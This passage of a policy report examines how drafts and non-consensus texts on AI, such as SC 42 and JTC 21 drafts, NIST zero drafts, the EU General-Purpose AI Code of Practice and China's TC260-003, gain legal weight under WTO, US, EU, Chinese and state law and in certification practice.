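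According to the WTO report on the case, a standard is international only if an international standardising body approved it. Such a body must have recognised activities in standardisation, and its membership must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The AIDCP did not meet the openness requirement because new countries could join only by invitation, and each invitation required consensus among the existing parties. Mexico called this a formality but did not show that a country that asked to join would automatically be invited.

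The Appellate Body used the six principles to interpret both requirements. It treated the committee's decision as a "subsequent agreement", a later agreement among a treaty's parties about its meaning, which courts must consider under the international rules on interpretation. The decision calls for openness without discrimination at every stage of a standard's development, so a body that admits newcomers only after the drafting is finished would not qualify. A body that follows the principles will also find it easier to show that its activities are "recognised". It does not need to have produced more than one standard.

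The Appellate Body's 2012 report in US–Tuna II says that an *international* standard may have to meet additional procedural conditions, and leaves open whether these include consensus or public availability of the text. Ten years earlier, EC–Sardines had seemed to settle that consensus was not required. The two reports are compatible if "standard" and "international standard" have different requirements, but EC–Sardines was also about an international standard. A country that relies on a text adopted over serious opposition is therefore taking more of a risk than EC–Sardines alone would suggest.

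### Basing a rule on an SC 42 draft

Suppose a country requires AI-controlled forklifts to record every time a person overrides the system. It copies the requirement from SC 42's logging draft, ISO/IEC 24970, during the enquiry stage. ISO and IEC are open to national bodies from around the world and have a long record in standardisation, so the finished text should easily count as international.

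Whether the country has to use the draft depends on what "imminent" means. The panel in EC–Sardines took the word to mean "likely to happen without delay", but the Codex standard was already complete, so the panel did not have to decide how far along a draft must be to qualify. Under the ISO/IEC timetable, up to 40 weeks can pass between the end of an enquiry and publication.

Completion is hardly imminent while countries are still voting in the enquiry, because the draft could fail or change substantially. If it passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication, so its completion is imminent in any ordinary sense. A draft in its final ballot probably qualifies too, since nobody can change its technical content and few weeks remain. An unchanged enquiry draft could therefore have no force under Article 2.4 in one month and bind the country a few months later.

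A late draft may also impose a duty on the country before it offers any protection. Article 2.4 mentions standards whose completion is imminent, but the presumption in Article 2.5 covers regulations in accordance with "relevant international standards" and doesn't mention unfinished ones. If an exporting country complains before ISO and IEC publish the standard, the country with the forklift rule can cite the draft as evidence that its rule is reasonable, but it probably cannot claim the presumption.

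The country may have to revisit its rule once the final standard is published. In EC–Sardines, the EU argued that Article 2.4 applies only when a country prepares and adopts a regulation. The WTO report rejects this and treats the duty as continuing, which is why a standard could count against a regulation older than the TBT Agreement itself. If SC 42 later changes the clause so that forklifts need to log only overrides that prevent an accident, the country would have to revise its rule or argue that the final standard is inadequate for the country's safety objective.

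If the country had instead copied the clause from a working draft, Article 2.4 would not require anyone to use the text, because SC 42's members have not voted on it and its completion is years away. The TBT Agreement would not forbid using it either, since a country may write its own rule where no relevant international standard exists or is imminent, provided the rule is no more trade-restrictive than necessary. But the working draft would add little to the country's defence, and the country would have to justify the requirement on its engineering merits. Foreign manufacturers may never have seen the text, and there would be a greater risk that the final standard contradicts the country's rule.

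### US federal law

The United States must follow the TBT Agreement and also has its own law on standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in regulation and purchasing instead of "government-unique" standards, which the government develops for its own use. An agency may do otherwise if a voluntary consensus standard would be inconsistent with the law or "otherwise impractical".

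Circular A-119 tells agencies how to apply the act. OMB defines a voluntary consensus standard by the process that produced it, which must have five attributes:

- openness to interested parties, without discrimination
- balance, with a broad range of participants and no dominant interest
- due process, including time to review drafts and access to other participants' objections
- an appeals process
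- consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity

The Circular's definition of consensus omits Guide 2's test of sustained opposition. The other attributes, especially due process and the right to appeal, protect objectors instead. A standard that includes patented technology qualifies only if the standards body has clear rules on disclosing and licensing the patents.

Agencies have wide discretion to use something other than a consensus standard. "Impractical" covers a standard that would not meet the agency's needs, or would be inefficient, more burdensome or less useful than another standard. An agency that chooses a government-unique standard must report its reasons to OMB through NIST. Before writing its own standard, it should consider private standards developed outside the consensus process if they meet its needs, have good technical and economic results and are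 widely used in the market. OMB included this option partly because many commenters wanted agencies to be able to use emerging-technology standards developed outside the traditional process.

The Circular deals with drafts only indirectly. Suppose an agency wants logging requirements for the AI-controlled forklifts in its warehouses while ISO/IEC 24970 is still a draft. If the finished standard would probably be practical and arrive in time, the agency should take part in the work, or at least monitor it, instead of developing its own standard. This can apply even when the draft is only a working draft. "In time" depends on the agency's schedule, so the test is more flexible than the "imminent" test in Article 2.4.

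If the agency needs the forklifts next month, it may use another suitable text, because no voluntary consensus standard exists yet. That text could arguably be the draft itself, since the Circular's general definition of a standard does not mention approval. The agency would have to respect the draft's copyright and, for a regulation, consider whether the people affected could obtain the text. Limited access would count against a working draft that only registered experts may read, and less so against an enquiry draft on sale from national bodies.

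Neither the WTO cases nor the Circular mentions the AI texts in this table, so the entries are inferences from the general tests.

| Text | International standard under the TBT Agreement? | Voluntary consensus standard under Circular A-119? |
|---|---|---|
| Published SC 42 standard | Yes | Very probably |
| Published SC 42 technical specification | Probably | Probably |
| SC 42 draft at the enquiry | Not yet, but it counts once completion is imminent | Not yet, but agencies should avoid duplicating it |
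| SC 42 working draft | No | No, but agencies should avoid duplicating it if it will be ready in time |
| EN 18286 | No | Uncertain |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | No | No |

A technical specification needs less support than a full standard, but the TBT Agreement does not distinguish between them. Countries could therefore have to use SC 42's planned requirements for functional safety, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, as a basis for their own rules, even if more than a quarter of the votes go against it.

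EN 18286 has more legal force in the EU than any SC 42 document. But CEN and CENELEC admit only European members, which makes them regional bodies under the TBT Agreement, so other countries do not have to base their rules on the standard. The standard might still qualify under the Circular, because OMB looks at how a body works and not where it is based. The difficulty is that, as NIST notes, CEN and CENELEC's processes are sometimes only partly open to participants from outside Europe. A US agency would also have to decide whether JTC 21 had enough balance, and the disputed figures on the committee's membership would make that hard.

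NIST's framework does not fit the Circular's categories well. No voluntary consensus body developed or adopted it, so it cannot be a voluntary consensus standard, however widely NIST consulted. It is not clearly a government-unique standard either, because those are specifically for government use, and NIST wrote the framework for voluntary use by companies as well as public bodies. An agency that wants to require the framework would probably do best to explain why no consensus standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, meets its needs.

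### California and Texas

The federal act and the Circular apply to federal agencies, not to state legislatures, which can refer to any document they like. Two state AI laws passed in 2025 refer to outside documents in very different ways.

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In it, a developer must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A draft might count as a best practice if developers generally follow it, even though it is not yet a standard in the usual sense. "Industry consensus" is easier to reach than consensus in a standards body, which has to consider the views of everyone with an important interest. A practice that all the major AI companies accept could qualify even if trade unions and consumer groups oppose it.

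SB 53 does not presume that a developer who follows a standard is managing its risks well. But a developer must comply with its own published framework or face a civil penalty. If the framework commits the developer to testing its models according to a dated draft on red teaming, that commitment is enforceable even though the standards body has not approved the draft. A developer that only wants to learn from a draft should say so in its framework.

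Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes. A defendant can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework. Instead of the Profile, the defendant can substantially comply with another "nationally or internationally recognized" risk management framework for AI.

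A public draft of a new NIST profile would probably not replace the final one as the "most recent version", because NIST issues drafts for comment and may still change them. A company that followed only the draft could miss something in the final profile. The alternative route depends on recognition rather than approval. SC 42's published guidance on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, should qualify. JTC 21's draft on the subject, prEN 18228, would be less likely to qualify while few people outside the committee can read it. In US–Tuna II, the Appellate Body thought that "recognised" implied both that people know about an activity and that they accept it as valid. Texas courts do not have to follow that reading, but a confidential working draft would be unlikely to meet either condition.

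## How regulators use drafts and other non-consensus texts

Trade agreements and US laws require officials to take certain texts into account. Officials also choose to use many others, including some that meet none of the criteria in those laws, because they need something to work from before a standard exists. The table is ordered roughly from the weakest effect on companies to the strongest.

| Official use | Text | Who relied on it | Effect |
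|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a standard | NIST's "zero drafts" | NIST, which plans to offer them to standards bodies | None until a standards body takes them up |
| Advising evaluators | NIST's draft on benchmark tests | A network of ten governments | Voluntary advice |
| Steering a draft | Six provisional drafts from JTC 21 | The European Commission | The working groups revised their texts |
| Turning guidance into a standard | The UK's code on AI cyber security | ETSI | A European standard, still voluntary |
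| Timing a law | The unfinished standards for the AI Act | The EU's legislators | High-risk rules apply 12 to 16 months later |
| Replacing a missing standard | The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The Commission and the companies that signed | Companies can use it to demonstrate compliance |
| Controlling access to the market | China's TC260-003 | Chinese regulators | Companies had to assess their services against it to register them |

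### NIST's zero drafts

The slides for NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) distinguish the agency's voluntary guidelines from consensus standards. But NIST also writes texts that it hopes will become standards. Its 2024 plan for AI standards mentioned guidelines that "might form the basis for a standard", and in March 2025 it started a pilot project to produce them.

A zero draft is a thorough draft of a standard that NIST prepares before a standards body has taken up the project. NIST says it repeatedly heard that AI standards were needed quickly, but also that they should draw on many kinds of expertise that standards committees usually lack. Because it is hard to do both at once, NIST consults widely first and then gives the standards body a nearly complete text.

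NIST asks for suggestions, chooses a topic and releases an outline. It then publishes a draft, revises it in response to comments, and submits the result to a standards body as a proposal. Dunietz's slides, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, show that NIST offered four topics and chose two. It left out technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, and terminology for the parts of AI systems and the people who work on them.

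NIST published the first zero draft in July 2026. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) covers what developers should tell the public about their models and datasets. NIST took comments on it until 16 September (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026). NIST has also published a detailed outline for the other topic, testing and evaluation, but had not released the draft itself by the end of July.

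A zero draft has no special status in a standards committee. If NIST wanted SC 42 to take one up, the proposal would presumably go through ANSI, the US member, and would need the usual votes. If the draft said that developers should publish the date of their newest training data, SC 42's working group could delete that line at its first meeting. NIST expects standards bodies to change the texts.

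The first draft matters because later drafters tend to argue about the text they are given. NIST alone decides which comments to accept, so it has a good deal of influence over that text. But anyone can read a zero draft for free and comment by email, and the comments go on the public record. Outsiders can't do that with a JTC 21 working draft.

### NIST's public drafts and who cites them

NIST also publishes drafts of its own guidance. Some of them have stayed drafts for a long time.

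| Document | Subject | Latest known status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people misuse powerful models | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Initial public draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for evaluating AI | Published |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Published |
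| AI 200-2 | Designing an evaluation to suit an organisation's needs | Initial public draft, August 2026 |
| SP 2400-102e2026 | Terms for attacks on machine learning, and defences | Initial public draft; comments close on 18 December 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks | Initial public draft; comments close on 22 February 2027 |

AI 800-1 has gone the longest without being finalised. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, and no final version is known. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no step after that date.

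The two finished reports, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, are mostly analysis. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces AI 800-3, which argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. AI 800-4 collects findings from workshops and earlier research, according to NIST. The guidelines that recommend particular practices, on misuse and on benchmark tests, are still drafts.

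The newer drafts use different terms. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains, and NIST's AI centre has changed its name to match. The "SI" in the title of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) therefore means AI in general. "Uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, compared with, say, searching the internet. NIST intends its draft on attacks to inform other standards by giving them a common vocabulary (NIST, 2026).

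AI 800-2 is the clearest case of officials relying on one of these drafts. NIST announced the consultation on it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives guidance for outside evaluators. According to its introduction, the guidance builds on existing best practice documents, "most notably" AI 800-2. The introduction does not mention that AI 800-2 is a draft, but it links to the initial public draft.

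The network took three design principles from NIST's draft. An evaluation should allow fair comparison between models, resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, and keep costs under control. The network refers readers to the draft for more detail on choosing objectives and testing AI agents.

NIST had helped to shape the network's views. It hosted a meeting of members in San Diego in December 2025 and said that the "preliminary consensus" reflected many of NIST's own efforts, including the draft of AI 800-2 (NIST (2026)). The network's citation of the draft is therefore not independent support for it. The citation does show that other governments found the text acceptable, but their officials did not vote on it as members of a standards body.

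The network's guidance is voluntary, but it could matter indirectly to regulators. The network points out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. An evaluator who follows the guidance to meet that requirement would be using ideas from an American draft to produce evidence for a European regulator.

NIST's texts usually gain force in the United States through contracts. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a law-firm article, discusses a 2026 NIST draft on protecting AI data centres. The article notes that contractors already have to follow some of NIST's finished security publications, and says the draft may enter procurement rules "when finalized". Companies that want to change such a requirement should comment on the draft, because there may be no later vote on it.

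### How the Commission steers JTC 21's drafts

The European Commission has more influence over a draft than an ordinary commenter does, because it will decide whether to cite the finished standard. In February 2025 it reviewed JTC 21's drafts for the AI Act. ETUC reported that the committee sent it six provisional texts, on trustworthiness, risk management, cybersecurity, data quality, quality management and bias. By April the Commission had returned preliminary assessments of all but the bias text, and the working groups were revising their drafts in response.

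The European Commission later described this as a review of "all draft harmonised standards", although ETUC's list omits conformity assessment, one of the ten subjects in the request. The Commission found problems with detail, scope and consistency, and also considered the review useful practice for its own staff.

The work remained behind schedule after the review. In April 2025, JTC 21 expected its drafts to enter public consultation one after another over the summer, but the quality management draft, which became EN 18286, did not do so until 30 October. The review may not have caused the delay, as the drafts may have needed more work than the committee thought.

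Between reviews, the Commission's observers attend JTC 21's plenary, working group and task group meetings and take part in a forum that tries to make the standards fit together. Their job is to give legal advice, such as pointing out problems that could prevent citation, not to vote or draft.

In practice, legal advice can be hard to separate from technical advice. Suppose a draft on human oversight lets one person supervise any number of systems, and an observer says that this would not satisfy the Act. The observer has given only a legal opinion, but the working group now has to write some kind of limit or risk producing a standard that gives nobody a presumption of conformity. The group could more easily ignore a trade union that made the same point.

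The Commission has to make the legal judgement at some stage, so early advice is still better than a late rejection. But outsiders cannot assess the advice because the Commission has not published it in any detail.

### The UK code that became a European standard

The UK government took a more direct route than NIST. In January 2025 its technology department published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, after a public consultation in 2024. The code's 13 principles run from designing a secure system to disposing of its data and models. From the start, the government planned to submit the text to ETSI as the basis for an international standard.

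ETSI published a version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. The specification kept the 13 principles and divided them into detailed provisions. An ETSI technical committee can approve a specification without a vote by national standards bodies. ETSI then put the text through the longer procedure for a European standard, which includes a public enquiry and a vote by those bodies, and announced EN 304 223 in January 2026.

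The same principles therefore had three different statuses within about a year. In January 2025 they were government guidance, and a company that followed them could claim only to follow a UK code. By April it could cite a specification from a recognised standards body, and after the national vote, a European standard.

The last step addresses much of the objection that officials wrote the rules themselves, because national bodies could reject the text and people outside the UK could comment through them. It is a weaker answer for anyone who disliked the basic structure, which the UK government had settled before ETSI began. ETSI also probably moved quickly in large part because it received a finished text that had already been through one consultation.

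EN 304 223, an ETSI standard, does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing a separate cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. A provider can use EN 304 223 as good evidence of current practice, but an authority may still ask whether it covers everything in the Act.

### How late standards moved the AI Act's deadlines

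A draft can affect the law by being late. The AI Act's rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and a year later to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. By late 2025 it was clear that most of the standards would not be ready in time.

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have tied the start of the rules to the availability of help for companies. In slides for officials from European Union governments that December, the Commission explained that the original timetable had not matched the time needed for implementation. Under the proposal, the Commission would decide when "adequate support measures" existed, and the rules for the listed areas would start six months later. If it made no decision, they would start on a fixed date.

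Parliament and the Council kept the fixed dates and dropped the trigger when they adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the rules | A Commission decision that support is available, or the final date | The date alone |
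| Listed areas, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| If standards are still missing then | The rules apply anyway | The rules apply anyway |

Under the Commission's proposal, if it had decided on 1 March 2027 that companies had enough support, the rules for recruitment systems would have applied from the beginning of September. Under the adopted law, they apply from December, regardless of when or whether the standards are finished.

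The slides list common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines, alongside standards, as "support" under the proposal. The Commission could therefore have written guidelines, judged them adequate and started the countdown to the date. It argued that this would give it power only to confirm that support existed, not to set the date. The distinction is a fine one, because the confirmation would have brought the date forward.

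The recitals of the law do not explain why Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger, but fixed dates remove an incentive to delay. If the start of the rules depends on finished standards, a company that would prefer to avoid the rules has a reason to prolong the drafting. No evidence has emerged that anyone in JTC 21 did so, and the proposal's final dates would have limited the benefit of delay.

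Delay also has a lasting effect. Under the Act, a company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the relevant rules apply can generally keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A system for ranking job applicants that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market without meeting the rules, whereas under the original dates it would have had to comply from its first sale.

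JTC 21's lateness was only one reason for postponing the rules. The recitals also mention late guidance, missing common specifications and member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. Parliament and the Council made the decision to postpone, whereas most official uses of unfinished standards do not go through a legislature.

The same problem could return in 2027. Under the recitals, the Commission should have support in place in good time, and it promised in its slides to issue guidelines to bridge the gap where standards are most delayed. These guidelines would be another non-consensus text, and they might be the only official help some providers have when the rules start to apply.

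### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

For general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, the EU started with a code rather than a standard. The Act's obligations for these models began to apply in August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had still not requested any standards for them and instead directed companies to the Code of Practice.

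The Code's drafting resembled standards work in some ways. About a thousand people and organisations signed up, including developers, academics and campaign groups, and four working groups discussed transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance. The important difference was that independent experts, appointed by the Commission's AI Office as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the text and decided what went into it. Participants could comment but not vote, and the chairs did not have to show that they had reconciled any particular group's objections.

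The chairs published drafts of the Code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025. Anyone could download each draft, so the public could see changes that would have stayed hidden in JTC 21. ETUC reported at the time that the March draft had two commitments for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and 16 on safety and security for providers of the models with the greatest risks. The final version has ten commitments on safety and security.

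Some changes affected policy as much as wording. The December draft required every provider of a high-risk model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. In March the chairs moved this risk to a list of further risks for providers to consider. Civil society groups objected strongly. In a standards body, these groups could have claimed sustained opposition from an important interest. The committee's leaders would then have had to try to resolve it, though they could still have gone ahead. The Code's participants had no such procedure and no right of appeal.

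Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. The workshops were useful because developers know what their testing can and cannot do. But a committee that claims to balance interests would have found it harder to justify separate meetings for one interest group.

#### The Code's legal weight

After the Commission and the member states judged the Code adequate, providers could rely on it to show that they met their obligations. Most of the largest developers signed, though Meta refused. A provider that does not sign must show another adequate way of complying. The Commission must also take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

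The Code gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their obligations, but following it does not give a presumption of conformity, so a developer must still demonstrate compliance. The Parliament's briefing notes that the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. This comparison fairly describes the Code's purpose but could mislead a company about its legal effect.

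The Act originally allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code general validity in the EU. The EU removed that power in the 2026 amendments because codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give the presumption, so formal approval was not strictly necessary.

Yet officials have begun to publish interpretations of the Code that resemble legal commentary. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing serious risks. It interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret statutes, by the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. It also considers general principles of EU law, such as proportionality, and ends with a checklist for companies.

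Commitment 8 requires providers to assign four kinds of responsibility: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This resource requirement would fit badly into a harmonised standard, because the Commission's checklist says that standards should set requirements for products, not for a company's resources. The Code's drafters could include it more easily, which is an advantage for models whose risks depend heavily on how the developer behaves.

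### TC260-003 and registration in China

China's regulators gave one non-consensus text more practical force than any other document discussed here has had. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules did not specify exactly how to assess a service or what result was good enough.

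TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied the details. It released a draft in October 2023 with two weeks for comments, and published the final text, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. It called this a "technical document", which is not a national standard and did not have to go through the full procedure for one.

TC260-003 requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, from discrimination and breaches of privacy to content that the state prohibits. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer.

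A chatbot that gave 890 acceptable answers out of 1,000 would therefore fall short. TC260-003 was neither a law nor a standard, but under its terms companies were to submit an assessment based on it when they registered, and the regulator could withhold registration. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024.

China then turned the document into a standard, issuing GB/T 45654-2025 in April 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, which is formally voluntary. When the standard took effect on 1 November, companies had already worked with the technical document for 20 months.

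The change of status probably mattered less to companies in China than it would have in the EU, where the legal effect depends on citation. In China the thresholds had force through registration, so a company that needed the regulator's agreement had to take them seriously whichever title the document had.

TC260-003 was also precise in a way that European drafters might want to match. An assessor can count acceptable answers, and two companies can compare their results. But someone still has to decide which answers are acceptable, and the listed risks include political content. That decision would not be purely technical even if the experts on a committee agreed on it.

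### Speed, and who can refuse

Officials who use these texts usually argue that they cannot wait for consensus standards. The Commission says a European standard takes six years on average, and an AI model can be out of date in months. Without a technical text, a regulator would have to judge each company case by case, which might be slower and less fair, and companies would have to guess what the regulator wanted.

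Critics reply that the speed comes from leaving people out. A vote lets countries stop a bad text, and a balance of interests makes it harder for one industry to write its own rules, but a public consultation provides neither safeguard. A thousand people may comment on a draft, but the people writing it can give more weight to ten of them.

How serious this is depends mainly on whether anyone can still refuse the text. Countries that dislike a zero draft can vote against it in SC 42. A developer that dislikes the Code of Practice can decline to sign and defend its own methods, though this puts it at some disadvantage. A Chinese company had no comparable choice about TC260-003 if it wanted to offer its chatbot to the public. People whom a system might harm are in a worse position in all three cases because they can neither refuse to sign nor withdraw from the market.

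The argument that there is no alternative to the Code also weakens with time. It was a good argument in 2025, when obligations were about to apply and no standard was available. By October 2026 the Commission had still not requested one, so it was partly responsible for the lack of an alternative. It may have been right to wait, because NIST has warned that a standard written ahead of the science can be unhelpful or incoherent, and methods for testing the most capable models are still changing quickly. If so, the Code is likely to remain in use for years, and its lack of a vote becomes harder to excuse as temporary.

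## How companies and auditors rely on drafts

Like regulators, companies have to prepare for the AI Act before most of its standards exist. Law firms and certification bodies have encouraged them to start with the drafts. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's guide to prEN 18286 written during the enquiry, described the draft as "the earliest dependable view" of the controls that authorities were likely to expect, but warned that details could change.

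### Uses inside a company

Companies usually start with a gap analysis, comparing their procedures with a draft and listing what is missing. CMS recommends a workshop where legal, product and engineering staff go through the draft clause by clause and assign each gap an owner and a deadline. The draft is a much more detailed checklist than Article 17, but a company cannot tell from it whether closing a gap will satisfy an authority.

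If a company has no procedure for reporting serious incidents, that gap matters whatever happens to the draft, because the Act itself requires one. The draft's clause on environmental sustainability does not appear in CMS's summary of the clauses that correspond to Article 17, so a company short of time could leave it until later.

A company can also use the draft as a plan for its management system. Annexes to the October 2025 draft match its clauses to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and to ISO/IEC 42001. This helps companies reuse what they already have. The parts that restate the law are the safest to rely on. For example, the draft's deadlines for reporting serious incidents (two days for critical infrastructure, ten after a death and 15 in other cases) come from the Act, so JTC 21 could not have relaxed them.

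Even clause numbers can change. *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a set of slides for a BSI webinar in July, refers at one point to clauses 7.4, 8.8, 8.9 and 9.7, none of which existed in the October draft. Elsewhere the slides use clause numbers that match the draft. A company that had labelled its procedures by clause number probably had to relabel some of them.

Companies can take contract terms from a draft. CMS suggests using the clause on supply chains to ask suppliers for audit rights, information on where their data came from, and help with monitoring after sale. A contract can give a draft more force than it has in law. If a supplier agrees to on-site inspections because the draft mentions them, it still has to allow them even if the final standard leaves them out. The contract should cite the draft by date and say what happens if the standard changes.

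CMS recommends mock audits that test a company's documents, supplier files, change logs and incident reports. The draft helps staff predict what an auditor will ask for, but it doesn't determine whether the company passes, because a notified body assesses the quality system against Article 17 itself.

AI developers can also refer to drafts in their published safety frameworks. A NIST draft gives them a vocabulary and a list of practices that outsiders can look up, but citing it does not show that their tests are any good. A dated reference lets readers check what the developer promised, and California's SB 53 can make that promise enforceable.

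### Assessments against drafts

Certification bodies also sell help with drafts. The day after BSI's webinar, SGS's *EN 18286* (2026) advertised gap assessments for EN 18286, which the Commission had not yet cited. It also advertised "readiness reviews" covering prEN 18228 and prEN 18282, which SGS called "harmonized standards" although both were drafts and the enquiry on prEN 18282 was probably still open.

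An assessor who has seen many companies' systems can be useful even when the text is unfinished. But the marketing tends to overstate the legal role of certification and third-party assessment. BSI's slides describe certification to EN 18286 as a possible route to presumed conformity, but the presumption comes from following a cited standard and does not require a certificate. The slides also state that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment, although Smith notes that providers can assess most high-risk systems themselves.

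BSI is the UK's national standards body, so it votes on the same European drafts that its certification business helps clients prepare for. Buyers should know about both roles, though they do not show that BSI's vote is biased.

Some advertising for certification to EN 18286 appeared before the standard was published. iTeh Standards, which sells standards online, listed it as "Not Published" and on the same page invited readers to connect with "accredited certification bodies for this standard". The sponsored entries named the bodies' accreditors, such as UKAS for BSI, but did not mention accreditation for EN 18286. Cloud Security Alliance's *Building EU AI Act Compliance with prEN 18286 and ISO 42001* presented "compliance with prEN 18286" as a way to comply with the Act while the standard was still a draft.

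### What an accredited certificate can show

A certification body audits companies, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent to do so. A customer who sees an accredited certificate therefore knows that someone has checked the certification body as well as the company.

Accredited certificates are for finished standards. *Transition Planning Guidance for ISO 9001:2015* (2015), from IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, let certification bodies compare a client's system with the enquiry draft while the standard was being revised, but they had to assess everything again before issuing a certificate. Work done against the final draft could count towards certification if the person making the certification decision reviewed it. IAF advised companies to prepare during the enquiry but to hold off on significant changes until the final draft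 settled the technical content.

The guidance was not binding and concerned a different standard, but its reasoning also applies to EN 18286. An assessment against the October 2025 text is useful for planning, but one against the text that countries approved in June 2026 is much better evidence. An auditor should still check the later assessment against the published version.

A certification body cannot issue accredited certificates for a newly published standard until it has been accredited for that standard. UKAS's *Technical Bulletin* (2026), about the new edition of the environmental standard ISO 14001, treats any certificate issued before then as unaccredited. A company that bought a certificate for EN 18286 in the first weeks after the standard was published should have asked who had accredited the certification body for it.

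Accreditation bodies use drafts too. IAF's *Transition requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2022) set binding rules for moving to a new information-security standard while that standard was still a final draft. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for auditors of AI management systems, among the requirements for accrediting certification bodies in the United States. Some early ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may therefore come from audits under draft rules, even though ISO/IEC 42001 itself was final.

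### The rules for auditors

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 as an international standard in 2025. According to ISO, it adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It covers audits against ISO/IEC 42001, not EN 18286. In Europe the same text was still a draft in late 2026, when CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) was open for comment in Lithuania from 11 August to 10 October.

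NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation body, reproduces many of the requirements. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, but only the team as a whole needs technical knowledge of the client's field. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system. The certification body needs insurance or a similar arrangement, with cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

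The rules on independence affect companies that buy help with drafts. A certification body may not provide its ISO/IEC 42001 clients with consultancy on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if the work is called an "assessment". It may teach general courses open to the public and check whether a client is ready for its audit, but it may not recommend specific solutions or use earlier advice to justify a shorter audit.

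A company may want both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a gap assessment against prEN 18228, the risk management draft. Its certification body can probably point out, as part of the audit, that the company has no procedure for reassessing risks after a model update. But if the body designs that procedure, it will later be auditing its own work, so the company would do better to buy the design advice from an unrelated firm.

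### ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17

ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious choice for companies that did not want to rely on a draft. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023 after it passed the international ballots, and auditors could certify companies against it. In 2026 BSI, which sells these audits, reported research in which 26% of organisations said they were taking steps to align with the standard. Those steps could be anything from reading it to passing an audit.

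The number of certified companies appears to be much smaller. Romania Insider's *ASSIST Software Clears One of the World's Newest AI Audits* reports that a software firm earned its certificate in May 2026 and describes the worldwide field as still small. Demand was still strong enough to attract auditors of uncertain quality, and *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001* mentions concern about a "wild west" of unaccredited providers.

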